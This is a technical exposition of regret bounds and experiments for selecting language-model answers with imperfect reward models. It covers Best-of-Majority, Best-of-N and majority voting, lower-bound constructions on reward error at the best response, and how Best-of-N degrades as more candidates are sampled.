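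"Monotonic" also slightly overstates the property. The definition only requires regret to stay below δ as N increases, so regret can still rise within that limit. Di and colleagues describe the property as a guarantee that more samples do not degrade performance, which is a stronger claim than the formula supports. Huang and colleagues are careful to say that their own method's performance may get worse with N if it starts out better than its guarantee, but will not fall below the guarantee.

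### Experiments on mathematics problems

Di and colleagues tested Best-of-Majority on three sets of mathematics problems: GSM8K, MATH-500 (harder, competition-style problems) and AIME24 (the 2024 contest described earlier). Qwen3-4B-Instruct again generated the candidates, and AceMath-7B-RM scored them. N was 2,000 for GSM8K and 500 for the other two, and k was 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10.

For every method on all three sets, the candidates were again groups of solutions with equivalent final answers, and each group's score was the average of its members' scores. A group's share of the batch served as an estimate of its probability. The grouping probably changed the comparison in two ways. The Best-of-N baseline chose the group with the highest average instead of the single highest-scoring solution, so it was already less exposed to one outlier score than ordinary Best-of-N. And a group with only one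 or two members has a noisy average, which is another reason to filter it out.

One threshold applied to all the problems in a set, in place of a separate 3/(4C*) for each. The values that they tried make sense as counts. In a batch of 500, a threshold of 0.003 amounts to 1.5 copies, so it removes only answers that appear once. The results for MATH-500, as the percentage of problems solved, were:

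| Method | Copies needed out of 500 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | – | 86.4 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| Best-of-N (α = 0) | 1 | 83.6 | 87.2 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.003 | 2 | 86.0 | 88.8 | 89.0 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.005 | 3 | 86.8 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.007 | 4 | 86.6 | 89.0 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
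| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.011 | 6 | 86.6 | 88.8 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 89.6 |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.015 | 8 | 87.4 | 88.8 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 89.8 |

*Guided-RLVR* (2026) lists 500 problems in MATH-500, so 0.2 points in the table is one problem. The filter helps most with a single submission. Removing answers that appeared only once solved 12 more problems than Best-of-N, and the strictest threshold solved 19 more. At k = 10, the best threshold solved one more problem than Best-of-N, and the two strictest solved slightly fewer.

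The advantage over majority voting was smaller. With one submission, the method solved five more problems than voting at the best threshold and two more at α = 0.005, but did slightly worse than voting at α = 0.003. Di and colleagues report that their method consistently beats both baselines on MATH-500, which is true at α = 0.005 but not at every threshold.

On AIME24, majority voting did far worse, solving 11 of the 30 problems at k = 1 and 18 at k = 10. At k = 1, Best-of-N solved 16, while Best-of-Majority solved 16 with α = 0.005 and 17 with α = 0.007. At k = 2, those totals rose to 18, 20 and 21, respectively. At k = 10, Best-of-N moved ahead with 22, while Best-of-Majority solved 21 with either of those thresholds and 18 with α = 0.015.

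This last result shows that a strict filter can discard correct answers. Discarding answers can only move the remaining ones up the ranking, so if Best-of-N solved a problem with ten submissions and Best-of-Majority did not, the filter must have discarded the correct answer. At α = 0.015 this happened on at least four of the 30 problems, and in each case the correct answer had at most seven copies among the 500. The theorem gives a threshold of 0.015 for C* = 50, and these problems probably had a larger C*. Dropping a few rare correct answers can be worthwhile with one submission, because they would seldom have had the top score, but with ten submissions more of them would have made the list.

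GSM8K shows the same pattern. With one submission, Best-of-N solved 83.6% of the problems, majority voting 82.7%, and Best-of-Majority between 85.3% and 86.2%, depending on the threshold. With ten, Best-of-N solved the most, at 93.3%, followed by majority voting at 93.0% and Best-of-Majority at no more than 92.7%.

These results do not closely test the 1/√k rate. On MATH-500 with α = 0.005, the share of unsolved problems fell from 13.2% with one submission to 9.8% with ten, whereas dividing by √10 would have brought it to about 4%. The bound sets an upper limit for each question and does not predict results on a benchmark. The remaining failures do not by themselves show a regret floor, because the correct answer may have been missing from the batch or fallen below the threshold.

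Di and colleagues varied N from 100 to 2,000 on AIME24, with k = 1, 3 and 5. They used α = 0.005, except at N = 100, where they used 0.015 because one copy is already 1% of the batch and the lower threshold would filter out nothing. Majority voting scored low throughout, and Best-of-N tended to get worse as N grew. From N = 200 upwards, Best-of-Majority beat both and did not decline much. These results match the theory, but with 30 problems, each is worth 3.3 points, so the small differences could be chance.

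Di and colleagues found the same overall pattern on AIME24 with InternLM2-reward, a weaker reward model without special training in mathematics. With a smaller language model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, Best-of-Majority matched Best-of-N on GSM8K and beat it on MATH-500 and AIME24.

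## Why no selector can remove the error at the best response

The upper bound for Best-of-Majority contains the full ε_opt term, no matter how large k and N are. An upper bound doesn't rule out a better method, but Di and colleagues give a short proof that no selector can remove this error, whether it votes, filters or randomizes. They construct a set of problems that give every selector the same information but have different best responses. A list of k answers that includes the best response to some of these problems must miss it on the others.

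### Six translations with the same score

Suppose k is 3 and the task is to translate a short phrase. The language model produces each of six good translations, A to F, with probability 5%, and a worthless answer the other 70% of the time. The reward model gives the worthless answer a score of 0 and each of the six translations 0.95. One translation is perfect, with a true reward of 1. The other five have a true reward of 0.95, so their scores are correct.

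Any of the six translations could be the perfect one, so there are six possible worlds. In each, C* is 20 and ε_opt is 0.05. Only the perfect translation has a wrong score, so the mean squared gap is 5% of 0.05², and the average error, its square root, is about 0.011. The worlds differ only in the true rewards, which the selector has no access to.

A selector that submits A, B and C loses nothing if one of them is the perfect translation, and 0.05 if the perfect translation is D, E or F. Its average loss over the six worlds is 0.025. Any other three translations give the same average, and a list that includes the worthless answer gives a higher one.

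### The proof for any k

The general construction has 2k good answers, y_1 to y_2k, and one worthless answer, y_0:

π_ref(y_i) = 1/C*,  r̂(y_i) = 1 − ε_opt  for i = 1, …, 2k

π_ref(y_0) = 1 − 2k/C*,  r̂(y_0) = 0

In world j, the true reward is 1 for y_j, 1 − ε_opt for every other good answer, and 0 for y_0.

These worlds must satisfy the theory's assumptions. The probabilities are valid if C* is at least 2k, which the theorem requires. The reward model is wrong only about y_j, so its mean squared error is ε_opt²/C*. This is within the limit of ε_RM² exactly when ε_opt² ≤ C* · ε_RM², which holds for every reward model.

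A list of k answers can include the best response in at most k of the 2k worlds. In each of the others, the best submitted answer has a true reward of at most 1 − ε_opt. The average regret is therefore at least

( (2k − k) / 2k ) · ε_opt = ε_opt / 2

An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the regret is ε_opt/2 or more in at least one world. Di and colleagues call this step the "averaging hammer". It is a standard tool in the theory of bandit problems, where a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs.

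Which world is bad depends on the selector. The proof by Di and colleagues shows only that every algorithm fails on some problem, although their lemma is worded as if a single problem made every algorithm fail. Their main theorem states the weaker claim, which is enough for a minimax lower bound.

The factor of one half comes from choosing 2k good answers. With M good answers, the same argument gives (1 − k/M) · ε_opt, where M can be any whole number from k to C*. For C* = 1,000 and k = 3, taking M = 1,000 gives 0.997 · ε_opt. So when the best response is rare enough that C* is much larger than k, even the constant in front of ε_opt in the upper bound for Best-of-Majority is close to the best possible.

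### Randomness, more samples and more knowledge

A selector might choose its list partly at random. Write q_j for the probability that the list includes y_j. This probability is the same in every world, because the selector works from the same scores and the same distribution of samples. A list has only k places, so

q_1 + q_2 + … + q_2k ≤ k

In world j the selector misses the best response with probability 1 − q_j, and each miss adds at least ε_opt of regret. The average regret is again at least ε_opt/2. In the translation example, a selector that picks three of the six at random has a regret of 0.025 in every world, while one that always submits A, B and C has a regret of 0 in half of the worlds and 0.05 in the rest. Randomizing therefore halves the worst-case regret but leaves the average at 0.025.

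Sriraman and Block use the same kind of tie for a single submission, but they don't average. Their reward model gives the same top score to a whole region of answers, so an algorithm can't tell them apart. They then place all the true reward on the part of the region the algorithm is least likely to select. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) treats a randomized algorithm as a random choice among deterministic ones. Its lower bounds are on the amount of computation required, not on regret. On some problem in its hard family, any algorithm that comes close enough to the target distribution must visit at least a sixth of all partial answers of a certain length.

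More candidates don't help either, because the proof doesn't depend on their number, N. A larger batch gives better estimates of how often the language model produces each answer, but even the exact probabilities are useless here, since all six translations have a probability of 5%. The lower bound also holds in Huang and colleagues' framework, where a selector receives the exact probability of every sampled answer along with its score.

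On many problems, it would help a lot if the selector also had the exact values of C* and ε_opt. The best response must have probability 1/C* and score 1 − ε_opt, so if only one answer had both, the selector could identify it. In the translation example, all six translations have both, so these values don't identify the best one. Adding 0.05 to every score to correct for the known error raises all six from 0.95 to 1 and leaves them tied.

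### The companion problem for the average error

A similar construction gives the other term of the lower bound. Di and colleagues again take 2k good answers with probability 1/C* each, but now the reward model gives all of them a score of 1. In world j, y_j has a true reward of 1 and the other 2k − 1 have a true reward of 1 − δ. The reward model scores the best response correctly, so ε_opt is zero, and all the error comes from overrating the others.

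The overrating has to fit within the limit on the mean squared gap:

(2k − 1) · δ² / C* = ε_RM²,  so  δ = √( C* · ε_RM² / (2k − 1) )

The averaging argument then gives a regret of at least δ/2 in some world, provided δ is at most 1, because the true rewards can't be negative. With C* = 20 and ε_RM = 0.02, the regret is at least 0.045 for one submission, 0.02 for three (where δ is 0.04), and 0.010 for ten.

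The two constructions put the reward model's error in different places, so k reduces only one of the terms. In the companion problem, every near-miss uses part of the error budget, so more near-misses mean a smaller δ. In the translation problem, the near-misses are scored correctly and use none of the budget.

### From two worst cases to one sum

The theorem gives a lower bound on regret of order ε_opt + √(C* · ε_RM² / k), but each construction produces only one of the two terms. Di and colleagues combine them by choosing, for any given selector, whichever problem is worse for it. The regret is then at least the larger of the two bounds, which is at least half their sum. The factor of two doesn't matter because the theorem holds only up to constant factors. For example, with k = 3, C* = 20, ε_RM = 0.02 and ε_opt = 0.05, the bounds are 0.025 and 0.02, so the larger is 0.025 and half the sum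 is 0.0225.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) has a proof with the same structure. In one of its two hard cases, one of two actions is slightly better, but the feedback is a fair coin flip regardless of which action that is, so no algorithm can learn which to prefer. The paper combines this case with the other to get its full lower bound.

This step has a small gap. Di and colleagues define ε_opt as exactly the error at the best response, but that error is zero in their companion problem. The companion problem therefore belongs to the class only if ε_opt is instead defined as an upper limit on the error.

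A single construction that contains both errors closes the gap. It is not in their paper, but it takes only a small change to theirs. Give all 2k good answers a score of 1 − ε_opt. In world j, let y_j have a true reward of 1 and the other good answers a true reward of 1 − ε_opt − δ. The reward model now underrates the best response by exactly ε_opt and overrates each of the others by δ. The mean squared gap is ε_RM² if

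δ = √( (C* · ε_RM² − ε_opt²) / (2k − 1) )

Missing the best response now costs ε_opt + δ, so the averaging argument gives

Regret ≥ ½ · (ε_opt + δ)

in some world, provided ε_opt + δ is at most 1. If ε_opt² is no more than half of C* · ε_RM², this is at least ½ · ε_opt + ¼ · √(C* · ε_RM² / k). If ε_opt² is more than half, ε_opt alone is already larger than 0.7 · √(C* · ε_RM² / k), so half of ε_opt is of the same order as the sum.

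The combined construction gives these numbers for C* = 20, ε_RM = 0.02 and ε_opt = 0.05. The last column is the upper bound for Best-of-Majority once N is large enough for the sampling term to vanish.

| Submitted answers (k) | From ε_opt | From overrating | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.062 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.042 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.009 | 0.034 | 0.11 |

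No selector can guarantee regret below the lower bound, and Best-of-Majority guarantees regret no higher than the upper bound. The upper bound is between three and four times the lower bound throughout.

### Can a selector read the answers?

The proof is correct, so any objection must be to its premises. The most natural objection is that a selector has more information than scores and frequencies. The six translations are different sentences, and a fluent speaker might immediately recognize the perfect one.

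Formally, the proof covers selectors that use the text. A selector can use the labels of the six answers, but any fixed rule for choosing among them, including one based on their wording, misses the best response in some of the worlds. However, the class of problems includes every world consistent with the scores, even those where the clumsiest of the six sentences is the perfect translation. Someone who knows the language can rule out such worlds. If they can rule out three of the six answers, three submissions cover the rest and the regret is zero.

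However, a selector that prefers D to B because D reads better is a second scorer, since it makes a judgement about quality that the reward model did not make. We can combine that judgement with r̂ into a new reward model, which has its own error at the best response, and the lower bound applies again to the class of problems with the new ε_opt. The new floor may be much lower, so adding a second scorer can be worthwhile in practice. Reading the answers can therefore help, but the theorem implies that the benefit has to come from better information about quality rather than a cleverer use of the old scores.

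The same reply applies to less obvious sources of information. In the AIME experiment, a selector could consider how much the scores of a final answer's solutions vary, as well as their average. This variation might be evidence of which answer is right, but using it would amount to scoring final answers differently.

### Do the scores have to be tied?

Reward models usually output many decimal places, so exact ties between different answers are rare. The proof uses ties mainly to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose the six scores are instead 0.9500, 0.9501 and so on up to 0.9505. These scores are the same in all six worlds, so the differences between them contain no information about which translation is perfect. A selector that submits the three highest-scoring translations submits the same three in every world, and misses the perfect one in three of the six.

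The error at the best response, ε_opt, now differs slightly from world to world, so a selector given ε_opt to four decimal places could identify the perfect translation. This has no practical use, because measuring ε_opt that precisely would require knowing the true best response. The argument still holds for a selector given only a rough value.

The construction requires near-misses, which are answers whose true reward is just below 1. This is a more serious restriction than the ties, and it makes the construction better suited to translations and essays than to competition problems, where an answer is right or wrong.

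### Does the worst case matter?

Nobody chooses true rewards to make a selector fail, so a bound on the worst problem in a class can greatly overstate the regret on typical ones. For example, if every translation except the best has a score and a true reward of at most 0.5, an ε_opt of 0.05 does no harm even with one submission. So ε_opt on a given question is not a lower bound on the regret for that question. Di and colleagues leave bounds that adapt to the individual problem to future work.

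The proof bounds the average regret over the 2k worlds, and the worst-case bound follows from that, so the result doesn't depend on an adversary. Anyone who considers the six translations equally likely to be the perfect one should expect a regret of at least 0.025 from every selector.

The expected regret can be lower if some worlds are more likely than others. Say the chances that A to F are perfect are 50%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 5% and 5%. Submitting A, B and C then misses the perfect translation only 20% of the time, for an expected regret of 0.01. These chances can't be worked out from the scores and frequencies, so they are extra information about quality, just like a reader's judgement of the text. Such information may be easy to get where a reward model has a known bias, such as underrating short answers.

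### What "irreducible" means

The error at the best response is irreducible in a limited sense, which applies to a class of problems. The class contains every combination of reference policy, reward model and true reward that fits fixed values of C*, ε_opt and the limit ε_RM on the average error. If C* is at least 2k, no rule for turning samples and scores into a list of k answers can guarantee a regret below ε_opt/2 on the whole class. A better guarantee may be possible for a particular reference policy and reward model, as when only one answer has the right probability and score. A reward model with a smaller ε_opt also puts the problem in a class with a lower floor. Huang and colleagues make the same point about reward-model quality in general, calling it an "inherent, information-theoretic barrier" because the true reward is unobserved.

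A comparable floor can arise earlier, when a developer trains the reward model. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that for every learner there is a true reward that forces a regret of order

√(C · ε) + R_max · √(C · log|F| / N)

Here F is a finite family of candidate reward functions, ε is the error that remains because no function in F matches the true reward, C measures coverage, and R_max is the largest possible reward. In this formula, N is the number of training examples, not sampled answers. More training data shrinks the second term but leaves √(C · ε) unchanged, even for learners that may return a function outside F. This floor also depends on the choice of F. A richer family may contain a function closer to the true reward, but it also makes log|F| larger and so requires more data.

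Jin, Yang and Wang describe the error at the best action as "impossible to eliminate", meaning that no method can remove it using a given dataset. In their simplest example, an action's reward is estimated by averaging past trials, and the variance of the estimate is one divided by the number of trials. Trying the best action more often would therefore shrink the error. Sampling more answers from a language model does not shrink ε_opt, because every copy of the best response gets the same score.

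## When the floor appears and when it disappears

The regret bound ε_opt + √(C* · ε_RM² / k) has one term that stays fixed and one that shrinks as k grows. With few submissions, the shrinking term can be so large that the floor hardly matters. Setting the two terms equal shows where that changes:

k = C* · ε_RM² / ε_opt²

This crossover point follows from Di and colleagues' bound, though they do not state it. If C* is 1,000, the average error is 0.02 and the error at the best response is 0.2, then C* · ε_RM² is 0.4 and ε_opt² is 0.04, so the crossover is at k = 10. Both terms are 0.2 there, and further submissions can at most halve their sum.

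The best response contributes ε_opt²/C* to the mean squared gap, so the crossover is 1 divided by the best response's share of that gap. In the example, the share is 0.00004 out of 0.0004, or a tenth. If the reward model is exact everywhere except at the best response, the share is 1 and the floor matters from the first submission. If the reward model is off by the same amount on every answer, the share is 1/C* and the crossover is at k = C*.

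These figures are rough because the bound holds up to constant factors. The upper bound for Best-of-Majority has a factor of 2 in front of its second term, which moves the crossover from 10 to 40.

Di and colleagues remark that regret scales as 1/√k when ε_opt is much smaller than √(C* · ε_RM²). That condition does not depend on k. In the same example with ε_opt = 0.06, the condition is met because the square root is 0.63, but the floor still becomes the larger term at about 111 submissions.

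The matching lower bound requires k to be at most C*/2. For the crossover to fall within that range, C* · ε_RM² / ε_opt² must be less than C*/2, which means

ε_opt > √2 · ε_RM ≈ 1.4 · ε_RM

This is a weak condition. If the average error is 0.02, an error of 0.03 on the best response is enough to meet it. A reward model that is no worse on the best response than elsewhere doesn't meet it, and for such a model the floor never becomes the larger term within the proven range.

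### Where the floor ends

Di and colleagues write that the ε_opt term "does not diminish as the number of candidates k increases". That is right under their condition that C* is at least 2k, but it can't be right for every k. Their proof has room for at most C* tied answers, so if C* is a whole number, the best it can do is

Regret ≥ (1 − k/C*) · ε_opt

This is 90% of ε_opt at k = C*/10, 50% at k = C*/2, and 0 at k = C*.

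A selector that knew the exact probabilities could have no regret, so the zero is not just a weakness of the construction. At most C* answers can have a probability of 1/C* or more, and the best response is one of them, so the selector could submit all of these answers without looking at any scores.

A real selector has only the observed frequencies, so it needs a somewhat longer list. Best-of-Majority keeps the answers with a frequency of at least 3/(4C*). Frequencies add up to 1, so at most 4C*/3 answers can pass. A list of that length can hold them all, so it omits the best response only if that response's frequency falls below the threshold. By the Chernoff bound from the earlier proof, the probability of this is at most exp(−N/(32C*)). For C* = 1,000, the floor therefore disappears by 1,333 submissions.

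Between 1,000 and 1,333, Best-of-Majority can still miss the best response. In a large enough batch, 1,300 near-misses with a probability of about 0.077% each would all pass the filter. If they had the same score as the best response, they could fill all 1,000 places on the list and leave it out.

When the best answer is common, the floor disappears after a few submissions. The invented answer 204, with C* = 20, is certain to be on a list of 26 if it passes the filter. If the language model gives the best response more than two thirds of the time, C* is below 1.5 and only one answer can pass, so a single submission is enough and the reward model is not needed. But the same essay almost never comes up twice, so C* for essays is enormous and nobody could submit enough of them to make the floor disappear.

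### The bounds in numbers

The table below uses the same example, with C* = 1,000, ε_RM = 0.02 and ε_opt = 0.2. Its lower bound comes from the construction in the previous section that contains both errors, but with M tied answers in place of 2k:

Regret ≥ (1 − k/M) · ( ε_opt + √( (C* · ε_RM² − ε_opt²) / (M − 1) ) )

M can be any whole number above k and up to C*, and each row uses the M that gives the highest lower bound. This M is 3 for one submission, about 95 for ten, and 1,000 for a hundred or more. At k = 1,000, no M meets the condition, and the lower bound is zero. The upper bound is the Best-of-Majority bound without its sampling term.

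| Submitted answers (k) | ε_opt | √(C* · ε_RM² / k) | Lower bound, any selector | Upper bound, Best-of-Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.24 |

With one submission, the upper bound is 1.46, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1. Going from 10 to 100 submissions lowers the upper bound by 0.27, while going from 100 to 500 lowers it by only 0.07. In the last two rows, the gap between the bounds widens. The proof of the upper bound doesn't use the filter's limit on how many answers get through, so the formula keeps the full ε_opt even where the floor is about to end.

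The upper bounds also assume a very large batch. The sampling term, 5C* · exp(−N/(32C*)), falls to 0.01 only when N is near 420,000. The theorem requires a smaller batch, about 273,000 for ten submissions, but at that size the sampling term in this example is still 1, so the complete bound is useless. The actual risk is lower than these figures imply, since with 80,000 candidates the filter drops the best response in only about 1% of batches. That is still 8,000 candidates for each of the ten submitted answers, and sampling more does not move the crossover.

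### Right-or-wrong tasks

The proof of the floor requires near-misses that earn partial credit, and competition mathematics has none. In that setting, the proof of the upper bound gives a much better result, which Di and colleagues do not state.

Suppose the filter works but Best-of-Majority leaves out the correct answer. Then all k submitted answers are wrong, and each has a score of at least 1 − ε_opt, since each scored at least as high as the correct answer. The reward model has therefore overrated every one of them by at least 1 − ε_opt. Each also has a probability of at least 1/(4C*). Together they contribute at least

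k · (1 − ε_opt)² / (4C*)

to the mean squared gap, which can't exceed ε_RM². So Best-of-Majority can leave out the correct answer only if k is at most 4C* · ε_RM² / (1 − ε_opt)². Once k is larger than that, the list contains the correct answer and the regret is zero, apart from sampling failures.

In the example, the limit is 1.6/0.64 = 2.5, so three submissions are enough. With partial credit, the same reward model could leave a regret of about 0.2 after a hundred submissions.

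A very large batch requires fewer than three submissions. The average error limits the combined probability of the wrong answers that outscore the correct one to at most 0.056%. This is below the filter's threshold of 0.075%, so if the frequencies are accurate, none of these answers passes and one submission is enough.

A less accurate reward model requires a longer list of submissions. If the average error is 0.1 and everything else is unchanged, the formula gives 63 submissions. No selector could guarantee success with fewer than 16, because an average error this large allows 16 answers to tie at a score of 0.8 when only one of them is correct.

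The error at the best response still matters here, but it affects how many submissions are needed instead of setting a floor. The exception is when ε_opt is exactly 1, because the correct answer then scores 0 and the formula gives no finite number. In that case, the near-misses in the lower-bound proof, whose true reward is 1 − ε_opt, also have a true reward of 0. They are therefore ordinary wrong answers, and the floor applies to right-or-wrong tasks too.

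The same argument covers tasks with partial credit if the best response has a clear lead. Let g be the gap in true reward between the best response and the second best. If g is larger than ε_opt, Best-of-Majority includes the best response once

k > 4C* · ε_RM² / (g − ε_opt)²

In the example, 18 submissions are enough if the second-best answer has a true reward of 0.5, and 161 are enough if it has 0.7. If it has 0.8 or more, the formula doesn't apply, and the list is sure to include the best response only if it has room for every answer that passes the filter. The floor therefore depends on answers whose true reward is within ε_opt of the best.

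*Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) gives a similar condition for a system that builds a proof step by step, choosing each step by its estimated value. If every estimate is within ε of the true value and the best step leads by more than 2ε, the system picks that step and loses nothing. The lead must exceed 2ε because the system could underrate the best step by ε and overrate a rival by ε. If small leads are also rare, meaning that the chance of a lead of u or less is at most proportional to u^β, the paper's bound on the total loss shrinks as ε^(β+1). With β = 1, halving ε cuts the bound to a quarter.

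The right-or-wrong result makes the theorem's floor less relevant to the tasks Di and colleagues consider. They cite mathematics problems to justify assuming a single best response, and all their experiments use such problems. The floor matters more in translation or writing.

### The rank of the best response

All these limits are for the worst problem in a class. On a single problem, regret depends on where the reward model ranks the best response among the answers that passed the filter. If it ranks seventh, seven submissions bring the regret to zero, while six leave it at 1 on a right-or-wrong task. ε_opt and ε_RM limit how low the best response can rank, but its rank on a given problem may be much better than that limit.

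One can read the AIME results of Di and colleagues as a record of these ranks. With Best-of-N, the correct answer ranked first on 16 of the 30 problems, second on two, third on one, fourth or fifth on two, and between sixth and tenth on one. On the other eight problems, it either ranked lower or was not in the batch. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) uses the term pass@rank-k for the share of problems with a correct solution among the k top-ranked solutions.

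With a filter threshold of 0.007, Best-of-Majority solved no more problems with ten submissions than with two. This lack of improvement looks like a regret floor, but near-misses can't have caused it because each answer is either right or wrong. More submissions would help only on problems where the correct answer passed the filter but ranked below tenth.

The rank of the first correct candidate can differ greatly between problems. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026) study a system that can use resources to check candidates one at a time and stops at the first correct one. If j wrong candidates outrank the first correct one, the system needs at least j + 1 checks, so the number of checks corresponds to k. They sampled 512 solutions per problem and kept only the problems with at least one correct solution. This left 27 problems from the HMMT, an American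 mathematics contest, and 83 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

Counting each check as ten samples, the smallest combination of samples and checks that would have succeeded in each trial, chosen with hindsight, included an average of 46 checks in mathematics and 9 in programming. When every problem had to get the same number of checks and all had to succeed, the averages were 416 and 332. A limit that works for the hardest problem can be many times what a typical problem needs. The mathematics figures overstate the ranks of distinct final answers because each copy of the same wrong number counts as a separate candidate.

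Dughmi and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need the rank in advance. It draws candidates in growing rounds and checks the highest-scoring ones after each round. If a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct, the algorithm's expected cost on every problem is at most 154 times that of the best policy given full knowledge of how scores relate to correctness. It did far better than this bound in the experiments, averaging 155 checks in mathematics and 61 in programming. Dughmi and colleagues also prove that no policy can have such a guarantee without some assumption about how scores relate to correctness. Without one, a correct candidate could be hidden among many that look the same, like the perfect translation among six with equal scores.

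This approach depends on learning the result of each check before running the next. A selector that has to submit all k answers at once must choose the length of its list in advance. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) chooses it using questions with known answers. It records how high an acceptable answer ranks on each question and uses those ranks to set M in the rule "submit the top M answers". It ranks answers by frequency rather than by reward-model score, but the same idea would work for scores. It separately marks questions where no acceptable answer was sampled, since a longer list can't help with them.

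A single M for all questions will be too large for easy ones and too small for some hard ones. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) instead uses a score cut-off that varies with the question. The submitted set then contains a correct answer exactly when the highest-scoring correct candidate meets the cut-off.

Neither method gives a lower bound on regret that adapts to the individual problem, which Di and colleagues leave as an open question. The closest later results, from Yano and colleagues and *Whether or Where?* (2026), are for a single submission. They use the distribution of scores on a problem to work out how the result changes as N grows.

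## One submitted answer from a growing pool: the worst case

Most people who want more candidates from a language model still want a single answer, so they keep k at 1 and raise N. The regret bound is then of order ε_opt + √(C* · ε_RM²), which simplifies to order √(C* · ε_RM²) because ε_opt is never more than the second term. With one submission, the average error is therefore part of the floor, and a larger N does not shrink it.

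The lower bound of Huang and colleagues, ¼ · √(C* · ε_RM²), does not contain N, so it holds even with unlimited candidates. To prove it, they take any selection method and pair it with a reward model that scores every answer 0. They then raise the true reward of answers the method returns less often than some better policy would, and lower it for answers the method returns more often, until the average error reaches ε_RM. The better policy concentrates on rare answers if the method mostly returns common ones, and is the reference policy itself if the method often returns rare ones.

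Their construction lets true rewards fall below 0, but the companion problem of Di and colleagues keeps them between 0 and 1 and gives a larger constant. Suppose C* = 1,000 and ε_RM = 0.02. Answers A and B each appear once in 1,000 draws, and the reward model scores both 1. One has a true reward of 1 and the other 0.37, but the selector can't tell which. Whatever it does, its regret in one of the two cases is at least 0.32, half of √(C* · ε_RM²).

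### How Best-of-N gets worse

Best-of-N can do much worse than this floor, because its regret can rise with N. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first systematic measurements of the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), and Huang and colleagues list three papers from 2024 that also observed it in Best-of-N. Huang and colleagues then supplied the theory. When there is a single best response and N is at least C*, their bound on the regret of Best-of-N is, up to a constant factor,

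exp(−N/C*) + √(N · ε_RM²)

As the batch grows, the first term, which bounds the chance that the batch lacks the best response, falls quickly, while the second, which bounds the damage from scoring errors, rises. The table gives both terms for C* = 1,000, with the second term at two levels of average error.

| Sampled candidates (N) | Falling term | Rising term, ε_RM = 0.02 | Rising term, ε_RM = 0.002 |
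|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| 2,500 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 4,000 | 0.02 | 1.26 | 0.13 |
| 25,000 | 0.00 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| 250,000 | 0.00 | 10.00 | 1.00 |

Regret can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless once either term reaches 1. With ε_RM = 0.02, that happens at N = 2,500, and the sum of the two terms never drops below 0.99. By the time the batch is likely to contain the best response, the bound no longer guarantees anything. With an average error a tenth as large, the bound is useful over a middle range of N, and the sum is lowest, at about 0.14, near N = 4,200.

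An invented problem with one overrated answer shows what causes the rise. The best response appears once in 1,000 draws and scores 0.999. The overrated answer is worthless, appears once in 2,500 draws and scores 1. Everything else is worthless and scores 0. The average error is 0.02, nearly all of it from the overrated answer, and ε_opt is 0.001.

Best-of-N with one submission succeeds here only if the batch contains the best response but not the overrated answer. The chance of that is 9% with 100 candidates and peaks at 43% with about 1,250. It then falls to 34% with 2,500 and 2% with 10,000, because a batch that large almost always includes the overrated answer. A selector with two submissions would submit both high-scoring answers and succeed more than 99% of the time with 10,000 candidates.

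More generally, an answer with probability p appears in a batch of N with probability at most N · p, so best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The average error can then be up to √N times as large as it was under the reference policy, which gives the rising term. A reward model can be badly wrong on rare answers and still have a low average error, but small batches seldom contain those answers. This is a worst case, and random scoring errors can have a different effect.

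Best-of-N needs a large enough N to bring in good answers, but its only protection against overrated ones is to keep N low. Huang and colleagues show that when there is one best response, the best compromise is an N of order C* · log(1/ε_RM). The regret bound is then of order √(C* · ε_RM² · log(1/ε_RM)), which is optimal apart from the logarithm. Finding this N requires knowing C* and ε_RM for the question at hand, which they note may be impossible in practice.

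Best-of-N does worse against a target policy that spreads its choices over several answers. The coverage coefficient is an average of probability ratios, and the largest ratio can be far above that average. Suppose the target gives 99% of its probability to answers in the same proportions as the reference policy, and 1% to an answer that the reference policy produces once in a million draws. The average ratio is about 101, but the largest is 10,000. If only the average is bounded, the falling term in the bound of Huang and colleagues shrinks no faster than about C*/N, so reducing it takes a larger N, which also raises the other term. With the best N, regret then scales as ε_RM^(2/3) instead of ε_RM.

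They also prove that a better analysis could not remove this weakness, because for every N there is a problem on which Best-of-N has regret of at least that order, up to logarithmic factors. With an average error of 0.001 and constants ignored, that means a regret of 0.01 instead of 0.001.

### Inference-time pessimism

InferenceTimePessimism, the cut-off method mentioned earlier, leaves N to control the amount of computation and uses β to control the caution. It aims for the distribution p over answers that maximizes

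E_p[ r̂(y) ] − β · ½ · ( C(p) − 1 )

where C(p) is the coverage coefficient with p as the target. The subtracted quantity, apart from β, is the chi-squared divergence between p and the reference policy. It is a natural penalty because the limit on the average error under p grows with C(p), so the selector pays for exactly what makes the scores unreliable. In the invented problem with β = 0.00063, always choosing the best response would cost 0.32, and always choosing the rarer, overrated answer would cost 0.79.

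The distribution that maximizes this expression gives each answer a probability of

π_ref(y) · max( 0, r̂(y) − λ ) / β

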